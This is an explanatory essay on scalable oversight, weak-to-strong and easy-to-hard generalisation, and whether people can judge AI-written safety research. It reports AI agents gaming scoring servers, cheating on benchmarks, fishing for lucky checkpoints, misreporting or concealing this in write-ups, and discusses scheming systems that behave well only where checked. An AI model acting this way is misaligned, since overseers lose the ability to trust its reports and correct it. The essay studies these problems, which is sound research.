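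Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which AI explanations helped people check facts faster but also led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing. An explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer because people take its fluency as a sign that somebody has done the work.

Another study they cite found that *cognitive forcing* reduces over-reliance more than explanations do. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can take the advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. The specialists in the DeepFact study committed to an answer first, which may be one reason they resisted most of the wrong suggestions. A hospital could ask the physician to mark doubtful sentences in a letter before it shows her the AI critic's list, but this would use up some of the time the critic was supposed to save.

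### From finding a flaw to confirming one

When AI assistance works, the judge only has to confirm a flaw rather than find it. This explains why the specialists in the DeepFact study could correct many of their mistakes once an AI system had shown them the evidence, but could not correct any mistakes that the system had also made.

An empty list of objections is harder to interpret. Suppose 20% of letters contain a serious error and the critic finds 90% of those errors. Among the letters with no objection, about 2.4% still contain one. If the critic finds only half of the errors, the figure is 11%. The physician sees the same empty list in both cases, so she needs to know how often the critic misses errors before she can rely on that list.

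Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of small checks could justify accepting a claim. Suppose a conference schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements, and an AI system says that it does. The organiser checks requirements at random, so the system can't steer the organiser away from a problem. If the schedule breaks ten requirements, 29 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it breaks only one, the organiser would have to check 95 different requirements for the same chance.

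More checks also give the organiser more chances to make a mistake. If the organiser wrongly fails a good entry 1% of the time and rejects the schedule after a single failure, then with 29 checks they would reject a perfect schedule about a quarter of the time.

Unlike a schedule, a letter or a research plan doesn't come with a complete list of requirements, so nobody can sample its possible flaws at random. The hospital can plant errors in letters and count how many the critic finds, but this only measures how often the critic catches errors that somebody thought of planting. If the critic and the letter-writing system learned from similar data, the errors that neither recognises may also be missing from the test.

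## Does judgement learned on easy cases carry over to hard ones?

A hospital could also have the physician judge only routine letters, where she can check every date and dose, and use a reward model trained on her judgements to score letters about rare diseases. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post on Leike's blog, describes the similar idea of training a model to be truthful on questions people can answer, in the hope that it will also be truthful on questions they can't.

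Researchers study two versions of this problem. In *easy-to-hard generalisation*, the labels are right but cover only easy cases, like the physician's verdicts on routine letters. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, the labels cover hard cases too, but some are wrong because the labeller is less capable than the model. The physician's labels would be like this if she also did her best to judge the letters about rare diseases.

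Both versions rely on the model having learned a lot about medicine in its initial training, so that it needs the labels only to learn what to report. But if the physician checks routine letters carefully, two rules fit every label: "this letter is accurate" and "the physician would think this letter is accurate". The rules give different answers only on letters she can't check, so the model can't learn from routine letters which one she meant. Mistakes in her labels add to the problem, because mistaken labels fit the second rule better.

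### Small models teaching large ones

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI simulated the weak-to-strong problem by replacing the human with a small model. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for comparison.

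They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image-recognition network that classified 56.6% of photographs correctly. The student scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Here it was 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42.

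The main experiments used language models related to GPT-4, and the results varied greatly by task:

| Task | PGR with plain training | Best reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the largest gap between models, by rewarding the student for trusting its own confident answers |
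| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some smaller gaps | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels on in stages |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | 30–40%, partly by using correct labels to decide when to stop training |

Reward modelling, the last task, matters most for training on human judgement and had the worst results. Even the 30–40% isn't available in practice, because getting it requires the correct labels, and a developer who had those wouldn't need the weak ones. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) called these results some evidence that training on human feedback won't keep working as models become more capable than their judges. Leike added that this is reasoning by analogy, since people differ from small models.

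The type of mistake matters as much as the number. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, a student trained on labels with random errors became much more accurate than its labels, but a student that could reproduce its supervisor's mistakes exactly barely improved on the supervisor. A student can learn a consistent mistake as if it were part of the task. EleutherAI points out that weak-to-strong generalisation therefore depends on the student not getting too good at predicting its labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also warns against training the student for too long.

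This is a reason to think the experiments were too optimistic. GPT-4 had no particular practice at predicting the mistakes of small models, but models trained on human writing get a lot of practice at predicting people. The language models' training data also probably included correct discussions of many of the benchmark questions. The photograph experiment avoids this second problem, because its student had not previously been trained on any image labels.

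### Judges and producers trained on the same easy problems

If judging is easier than producing, a judge trained on easy problems should do better on hard ones than a producer trained on the same problems. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. They gave their models solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3 but only the questions at levels 4 and 5. The models had 7 or 34 billion parameters, and the solutions came from the PRM800K and MetaMath collections.

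Leaving hard solutions out of the producers' training reduced their accuracy surprisingly little. The larger model solved 32.2% of the test problems across all five levels after imitating only MetaMath's easy solutions, and 35.4% after imitating solutions at every level. With PRM800K, the figures were 24.8% and 25.6%.

The judges learned from easy problems to tell whether each step of a solution was right, and in some versions whether the final answer was right too. Sun and colleagues first used them to select answers. A producer wrote many solutions to a problem, and each solution counted as a vote for its answer. Solutions the judge scored highly counted for more, whereas a plain vote counts all solutions equally.

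Choosing answers with a judge trained on easy problems beat a plain vote, and the margin was wider on hard problems. The larger model reached 52.5% across all difficulty levels with 1,024 solutions per problem, while plain votes among 256 solutions reached 43–46%. Even a 7-billion-parameter judge improved the answers of the 34-billion-parameter producer.

The same approach worked for programming. The larger model's programs for interview-level problems passed every test 3.3% of the time when it wrote one program per problem, and 10.7% of the time when a judge trained only on introductory problems picked the best of 16. On the 100 competition-level problems, the share rose from 0% to 3%.

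Sun and colleagues also used the judges to reward a 7-billion-parameter producer during reinforcement learning. The judge could score attempts at hard problems, for which the producer had no answer key:

| Training | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K: imitating easy solutions | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| … then rewards for right answers to easy problems | 42.0% | 14.1% |
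| … or those rewards plus the judge's scores on all problems | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath: imitating easy solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| … then rewards for right answers to easy problems | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| … or those rewards plus the judge's scores on all problems | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| MetaMath: imitating solutions at all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% |

The last model trained with a judge solved 34.0% of the problems, slightly more than an earlier system trained on all levels (33.0%). Most of the improvement was on easy problems, though Sun and colleagues present the result as a success for easy-to-hard generalisation. Judging from the percentages, the test had about 262 hard problems. With PRM800K, the producer solved 39 of them when the judge helped to train it and 37 when it learned only from right answers to easy problems. With MetaMath, the numbers were 42 and 40. A difference of two problems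 could easily be luck. When Sun and colleagues used a different training algorithm with the judge's scores on all problems, the MetaMath producer solved 28 hard problems, down from 39 before reinforcement learning.

The selection results are therefore the better evidence. They show that a judge trained on easy problems can still recognise something about good solutions to hard problems that a vote misses, but not that judges lose less accuracy than producers as problems get harder. Sun and colleagues measured how much the judges improved the producers' answers, not how often the judges were right at each level of difficulty. The judges also learned from labels on individual steps, which the producers never used.

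### Easy for whom?

People assign the difficulty levels of competition problems, but different problems may be hard for a model. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated questions in six benchmarks by how well thousands of language models had answered them. These ratings correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. They then sorted each benchmark's questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped less the further the test level was from the training level, and some models did worse than before training.

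Other results are mixed. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy planning tasks improved performance on harder ones with every method except plain imitation. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained on the hardest problems did best on a balanced test. Both studies trained models to produce work rather than judge it, so they don't contradict what Sun and colleagues found about judges.

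A hospital that can't get reliable labels for hard letters can't act on the advice to train on harder cases. But some letters that a physician finds easy to judge may be hard for a model, so her reliable labels could cover a wider range of difficulty for the model than she would expect.

### Doing without human labels

If the labels only point to something the model already knows, perhaps the model can supply them itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method that searches for the set of labels that best fits together according to the model. It scores a set of labels as follows, where α sets the balance between the two parts:

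score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

Suppose the model has to label claims about which behaviour is more harmless. If "honesty is more harmless than lying" is marked true, the model will predict that "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests" is also true, so marking both true scores well. Marking every claim true would also make the labels predictable, but "lying is more harmless than honesty" would then be marked true too, and the contradiction would lower the score. The search usually starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

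The method did almost as well as training on correct labels. Models trained on their own labels judged 77.0% of solutions to school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. In another test, the model had to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right 79.7% of the time, compared with about 60% for people, so on this task the method drew out an ability that training on human labels would have hidden.

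All these tests had an answer key. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model that had learned from 5,000 pairs of answers without human labels. There was no answer key for this assistant's responses, so another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored them. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. These scores reflect the judgement of another AI, which could share the assistant's blind spots.

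The method can't find a standard that nothing in the model's training suggests. When Wen and colleagues defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. A hospital's rule that casts don't come off on Fridays would pose the same problem. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains the method's successes by arguing that what a model learned in its initial training is the best available guide when there are no labels. If so, the method should also preserve any mistake that fits with the rest of what the model learned.

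Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods under less favourable conditions, including a cheaper relative of this one. They found three kinds of failure:

- *Something else stands out more than truth.* When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, accuracy usually fell by more than 10 percentage points.
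- *Almost all the examples are good.* When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, most methods were poor at telling safe commands from malicious ones.
- *There is no right answer.* The methods were about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics.

One easy-to-hard method did surprisingly well on the second test. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter model as it processed statements about which of two numbers is larger. Given a safe and a malicious sequence of commands, the classifier would rank the safe one higher 87% of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 67%. Combining labels for easy cases with the model's own consistency helped in some cases, but no combination was reliable. Canavan and colleagues warn that without correct labels, developers may not notice such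 failures until they do serious harm.

### AI researchers work on the problem

Because PGR is a single number, AI agents can search for methods that raise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents do this. The task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, with a half-billion-parameter model supervising one eight times its size. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, and Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000.

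This doesn't mean that weak labels are now nearly as good as correct ones, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR. Some agents worked out labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the PGR rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On the programming task, some ran the code instead of using the weak model's judgements.

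The researchers therefore tested two of the methods on data the agents hadn't used to develop them. The best method worked on both mathematics and programming, while the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. This method had reached 0.78 in the original experiment, but here it improved the result by only half a percentage point, which could have been noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, but either way the search hadn't produced a method that worked everywhere.

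In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap between an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and a perfect score, while the released version closed 72%. These are better tests of whether a method carries over, but Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

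### How would anyone know that it had worked?

Every PGR depends on correct labels, and so does every score that Sun and colleagues report. These methods therefore face the same objection as sandwiching, that researchers can confirm success only on cases people can already judge. A reward model that judges 95% of routine letters correctly might judge only half of the letters about rare diseases correctly, and the hospital wouldn't notice the drop in accuracy.

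One reply is to hold back some of the harder cases that people can judge and use them for testing. A hospital could train on routine letters and test on letters about complicated but well-understood illnesses. If accuracy falls steadily as the letters get harder, the hospital should expect it to be even lower on rare diseases. If accuracy holds up, that is encouraging, but the test still doesn't cover rare diseases.

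In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Ansh Radhakrishnan argues that this last gap may be smaller than it looks, because the subjects people can't judge aren't always harder than those they can. For example, designing secure cryptography may be as hard as making advanced AI safe, but people have spent far longer learning to check cryptography. Developers could train a model on hard subjects with reliable labels and hope that its judgement carries over to another subject of similar difficulty. Radhakrishnan expects this to be easier than going from easy cases to hard ones. But a model trying to deceive its developers could probably tell which subjects they can check, and behave well only on those.

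Later outcomes can provide some of the missing labels, but Leike points out that they shouldn't be used to learn whether an AI agent's plan would harm someone, because that would mean carrying out the plan and risking the harm. Leike prefers to damage an output deliberately and test whether the judge ranks the damaged version lower. This works even if nobody knows how good the original was, since the damaged version is very probably worse. It is hard to make the damage resemble real AI mistakes, so Leike also suggests training models to plant subtle flaws.

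Developers can also combine generalisation with scalable oversight. Radhakrishnan suggests letting a person see an AI critic's objections before choosing between two outputs, then training the model only on the choices the person feels confident about. This could extend reliable labels towards harder cases, so the model would not have to generalise as far.

Choosing the cases people are most confident about helps only if they tend to judge those cases correctly. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels their small models were most confident about. This helped when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate. The small models' confidence also matched their accuracy fairly well, whereas people's confidence often doesn't.

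## Can people judge AI safety research done by AI?

Several plans for building advanced AI safely depend on AI systems doing much of the safety research and people judging the results. Most of that research is on *alignment*, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. If people can't tell good alignment research from bad, they could approve a dangerous system because the research supporting its safety looked convincing.

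### The case for delegating

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argued that developers would only need an AI system that can do useful alignment research and enough skill to judge its work. They wouldn't have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. The system wouldn't have to be perfect, because people would discard whatever they couldn't rigorously check.

Leike's evidence that people could judge AI safety research done by AI is mostly general evidence about sport, products and peer review, and he concedes that it doesn't settle the matter for alignment. He also argues, as one of Wentworth's critics did, that if judging a solution to alignment were no easier than finding one, a person who found one couldn't convince anybody else, and every AI company would have to solve alignment for itself.

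That argument makes it plausible that people can recognise a good solution when somebody explains it. But delegation also requires them to reject bad solutions that look good, and the argument gives less reason to think they can. Leike also notes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether a given piece of conceptual work is real progress.

Leike's doubts about judging code that nobody can safely run also apply to safety research done by AI, as does the warning about work designed to fool the judge. For example, programs that play Go better than any human still lose to simple tricks aimed at their weaknesses. Alignment research would influence how developers build the next AI system, so a hostile system could use flawed research to gain power. Leike therefore wants people to examine this research more closely than other AI work.

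### A client who doesn't know what to ask

Wentworth's reply, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, starts with a comedy video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

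Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to be clients of this kind. Suppose somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it proposed, and it answers yes. A colleague examines the model's internal activity and finds that it is only predicting the text that usually follows such a question online. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them. None of them notices that a prediction about internet text is no evidence that the plan will work.

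The colleague's finding in this story is correct, but the boss misunderstands what it shows, so checking the finding again wouldn't help. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

Better tools would prevent some mistakes in judging alignment research, but their designers would need to know which mistakes are likely. Wentworth recalls a story about pilots who kept retracting the landing gear by accident until designers, who knew about the problem, put a small rubber wheel on its lever.

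A reviewer of the essay suggests training AI systems to explain their answers as usefully as possible, but notes that people who can't judge alignment research can't check whether that training still works when the subject is alignment. The reviewer nevertheless expects some benefit from delegation if developers go one step at a time and have strong safeguards against deception. Wentworth's own advice is to learn more about alignment before delegating.

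### Measurable scores, experiments and concepts

How much a judge needs to know depends on the kind of research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes three kinds:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Work with a measurable score | See whether the score improves | Making a model flatter its users less |
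| Ordinary experiments | Interpret the results and test them with more experiments | Comparing ways to help people judge AI outputs |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a system is safe |

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging experimental science, because experiments keep producing new evidence and mathematics gives them another way to check. Their record is much weaker in subjects such as philosophy and futurism, where experts keep disagreeing for a long time. Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first. AI systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on methods such as debate, and people could use the best ones to judge conceptual work.

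Good evidence already supports automating work that has a measurable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. They also paid 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for the same benchmarks. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the agents' best method did better on all seven.

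The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers couldn't. The agents' result for each kind of misbehaviour was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Monitoring caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The monitoring may have missed other cases.

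A benchmark score can show whether a method reduced measured flattery, but not whether the benchmark measures the right thing or whether success on ten benchmarks makes a system safe. Carlsmith accepts that any safety assessment is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

### Judging the work or judging its source

Carlsmith also distinguishes *output-focused* from *process-focused* evaluation. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can check its equations (the output) or find out who wrote it and how (the process), and most people do some of both.

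This distinction weakens Leike's argument about human researchers convincing each other. When a colleague presents a solution, others usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They have much less reason to assume this about an AI system trained to win approval. So even if people judge alignment research by humans well, they may be worse at judging alignment research by an AI system.

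Besides judging an AI system's output, researchers can gather evidence about the process that produced it. They can study how the system's behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't, or look for signs of deception in its internal activity. The worse people are at judging the output, the more they have to depend on this evidence. But somebody has to judge the evidence too, and a deceptive system could try to distort it.

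### How sound studies can support a false conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that delegation could go badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to mislead anyone. They consider a plan in which people and the current AI system estimate how likely a new system is to be *scheming*, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new system, which then helps to assess its successor.

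Their argument has four main steps:

1. Nobody can directly measure how a powerful system would behave when it has a chance to do serious harm. Researchers measure substitutes, such as honesty tests and the behaviour of weaker models, and then have to judge what the results imply. They also have to combine many uncertain results into one estimate. People make systematic mistakes on both tasks.
2. AI systems that learn from human judgement will therefore make mistakes that people don't catch.
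3. Those mistakes will probably be harder to catch than the mistakes in human research.
4. In most sciences, later results expose mistakes. Here the first clear sign of a mistake could be a dangerous system already in use.

They give five reasons for the third step:

- Training on approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers tend to miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't, so reviewers don't look for them. An AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test that it is taking a test.
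- Copies of one model share their training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.
- AI systems can produce more studies than people can read carefully, and connections between the studies become harder to spot.
- Some solutions may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

These are mostly predictions, and some may be less serious than they sound. An unfamiliar mistake may still be easy to spot. More research also means more attempts to replicate earlier results. And people can reject any argument they can't follow, although that may mean not deploying the system, which would be expensive for a company racing its competitors.

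Combining results would still be a problem even if every study were sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system isn't scheming. If all ten depend on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, they can all be misleading.

A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that, before any tests, researchers think a system is as likely to be scheming as not. Each study always clears a system that isn't scheming, but it also clears a scheming one half of the time. The middle column below assumes that the studies make their mistakes independently. The last column assumes a 10% chance that they share a false assumption which makes all of them clear any system. I have adjusted their other mistakes so that each study still clears a scheming system half of the time:

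| Studies that clear the system | Chance of scheming, independent studies | Chance of scheming, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 11% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

Each study's error rate is the same in both columns, so a reviewer who checked the studies one at a time would find no difference. After ten studies, someone who wrongly assumed the studies were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 90. Another 90 studies of the same kind would barely reduce the risk, and a single study that didn't depend on the shared assumption would reduce it more.

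People can look for shared assumptions, and some are obvious, such as when two papers use the same technique. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that others will be unknown, and that reviewers also share biases. They don't think current methods of AI assistance solve this. Debate, for instance, works best when a conclusion follows logically from smaller claims, but assessing safety means combining probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways.

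### Claims that are unsafe to test

Physicists eventually gave up the aether because experiments went against it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, explains that alignment researchers may not get such clear feedback because their tests are often either dangerous or indirect. In the same way, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but could kill them, while testing it in a dish is safe but the result may not hold for people.

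Developers who want more capable AI can often find a reasonable compromise, such as training a system to make money with a virtual portfolio before giving it a real one. It is hard to tell in advance whether an idea for improving AI is good, but benchmark scores eventually show whether it worked. Measuring the resulting system's abilities is usually safe, though the system itself may be dangerous.

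The claim that a system far more capable than people won't try to take control from them is hard to test safely. A direct test would give the system the opportunity to take control, which could be disastrous if the claim is false. Researchers therefore have to rely on tests of weaker systems, or on whether the argument for safety convinces people. Even if AI speeds up both capabilities and alignment research, alignment could fall behind because its researchers get worse feedback.

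According to the note, the crux is whether alignment has any tests that are both fairly safe and fairly direct. This depends partly on how much successive AI systems resemble each other. One commenter is encouraged that progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between models. If that continues, tests of one model should be fairly informative about the next. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that one new ability could undermine many results at once. For example, if a system learned to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable.

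### Experts review research by AI agents

No experiment has tested whether people can judge a complete safety assessment written by AI. But several studies from 2026 show how well people and models judge AI-written research in related fields.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors, who were unusually well prepared to judge the results, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

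They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, and their early ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small or artificial tests and didn't find better ones. One agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that the model's internal activity contained no useful signal, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

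The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. But the papers seem to have been clearly poor, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. The study shows that experts who have spent months on a question can reject weak answers to it. People judging new alignment research would seldom have that preparation, and they would also need to spot wrong answers that look strong.

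The agents also had AI reviewers. The one built into their system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the flaws that the authors later found. But it usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that the authors rejected outright, and it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues see signs that models judge research better than they produce it, but they can't confirm this because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have looked just as good.

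### When the write-up doesn't match the work

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to cheat, but Owen and Bye (2026) did in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Their research group, Epoch AI, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. After allowing for how much Sol's method slowed training, Epoch AI credited it with 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method made no real improvement.

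Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which raises the best score by luck alone. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 points above its average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also overstated how novel their methods were.

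The researchers could see this because they had the models' reasoning and experimental records. Someone with only the write-ups would have been much less likely to notice it, since most of the statements in them were not false. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all of an AI system's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

Records of how the work was done can also make it easier to check. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers, mostly their own, and listed what a successful one would have to show. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers. An AI judge then compared each paper with its code and logs. None of the papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent hadn't done or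 numbers that contradicted the logs.

Judging the papers took 63 hours, about 3% of the 1,943 hours it took to produce them. Judging was clearly faster, but the scientists had already done the hard part by deciding what to check. The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it broke any one condition. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents that produced the papers. It passed 11 of its own 15 papers on integrity, and six of the next best agent's. That may reflect real progress, or the judge may have been lenient towards its own work.

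All the agents in these studies may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Better agents will make fewer obvious mistakes, so expert reviewers may find it harder to reject their bad papers.

### Can models find the flaws for people?

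If people can't read everything, they will want AI systems to do some of the reviewing. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise a badly designed experiment. They summarised experiments from leading machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one serious flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. The edits typically changed only 2% of the text.

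Models saw two versions of each design and had to choose the sounder one. They got credit only if they chose correctly in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on the 1,858 pairs. When models rated each design on its own, which is closer to real reviewing, Opus 5 rated the sound version higher 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These scores are hard to translate into everyday reliability. The researchers removed pairs that several models found easy, which lowers the scores. Human experts also judged that only about 86% of the pairs had a valid flaw, so even a perfect reviewer might not score 100%. On the other hand, each design had one planted flaw, whereas real proposals can have several that interact.

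The models' explanations are more informative than the scores. Often a model mentioned the flaw but didn't treat it as decisive. Some models preferred the flawed design because it described its procedure in more detail, or because it followed common practice. One flawed design leaked information that the method shouldn't have had, and a model credited the design because the leak was "explicitly disclosed". The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study also found serious problems but gave them too little weight.

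Models did better on a harder subset of the pairs when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. A real reviewer wouldn't have either hint. Telling a model to expect a flaw could also make it invent one, but this test can't measure that because every pair contained a flawed design.

Results from economics are more encouraging. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors models find in papers that evaluate public policies. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol found 99% of the errors when each paper contained one, while the best models eighteen months earlier found about 30%. The researchers measured false alarms with an older model, so the study doesn't show how many of Sol's other objections would be mistaken.

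The benchmark also covers only the kinds of error the researchers catalogued. A reviewer that finds nearly all of those could save people a lot of work on safety research too. But it might not notice that ten studies share a false assumption, because no single study shows that the assumption is shared. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could test for this. One team would use an AI system to hide errors across a collection of papers, and another would try to find them with AI help.
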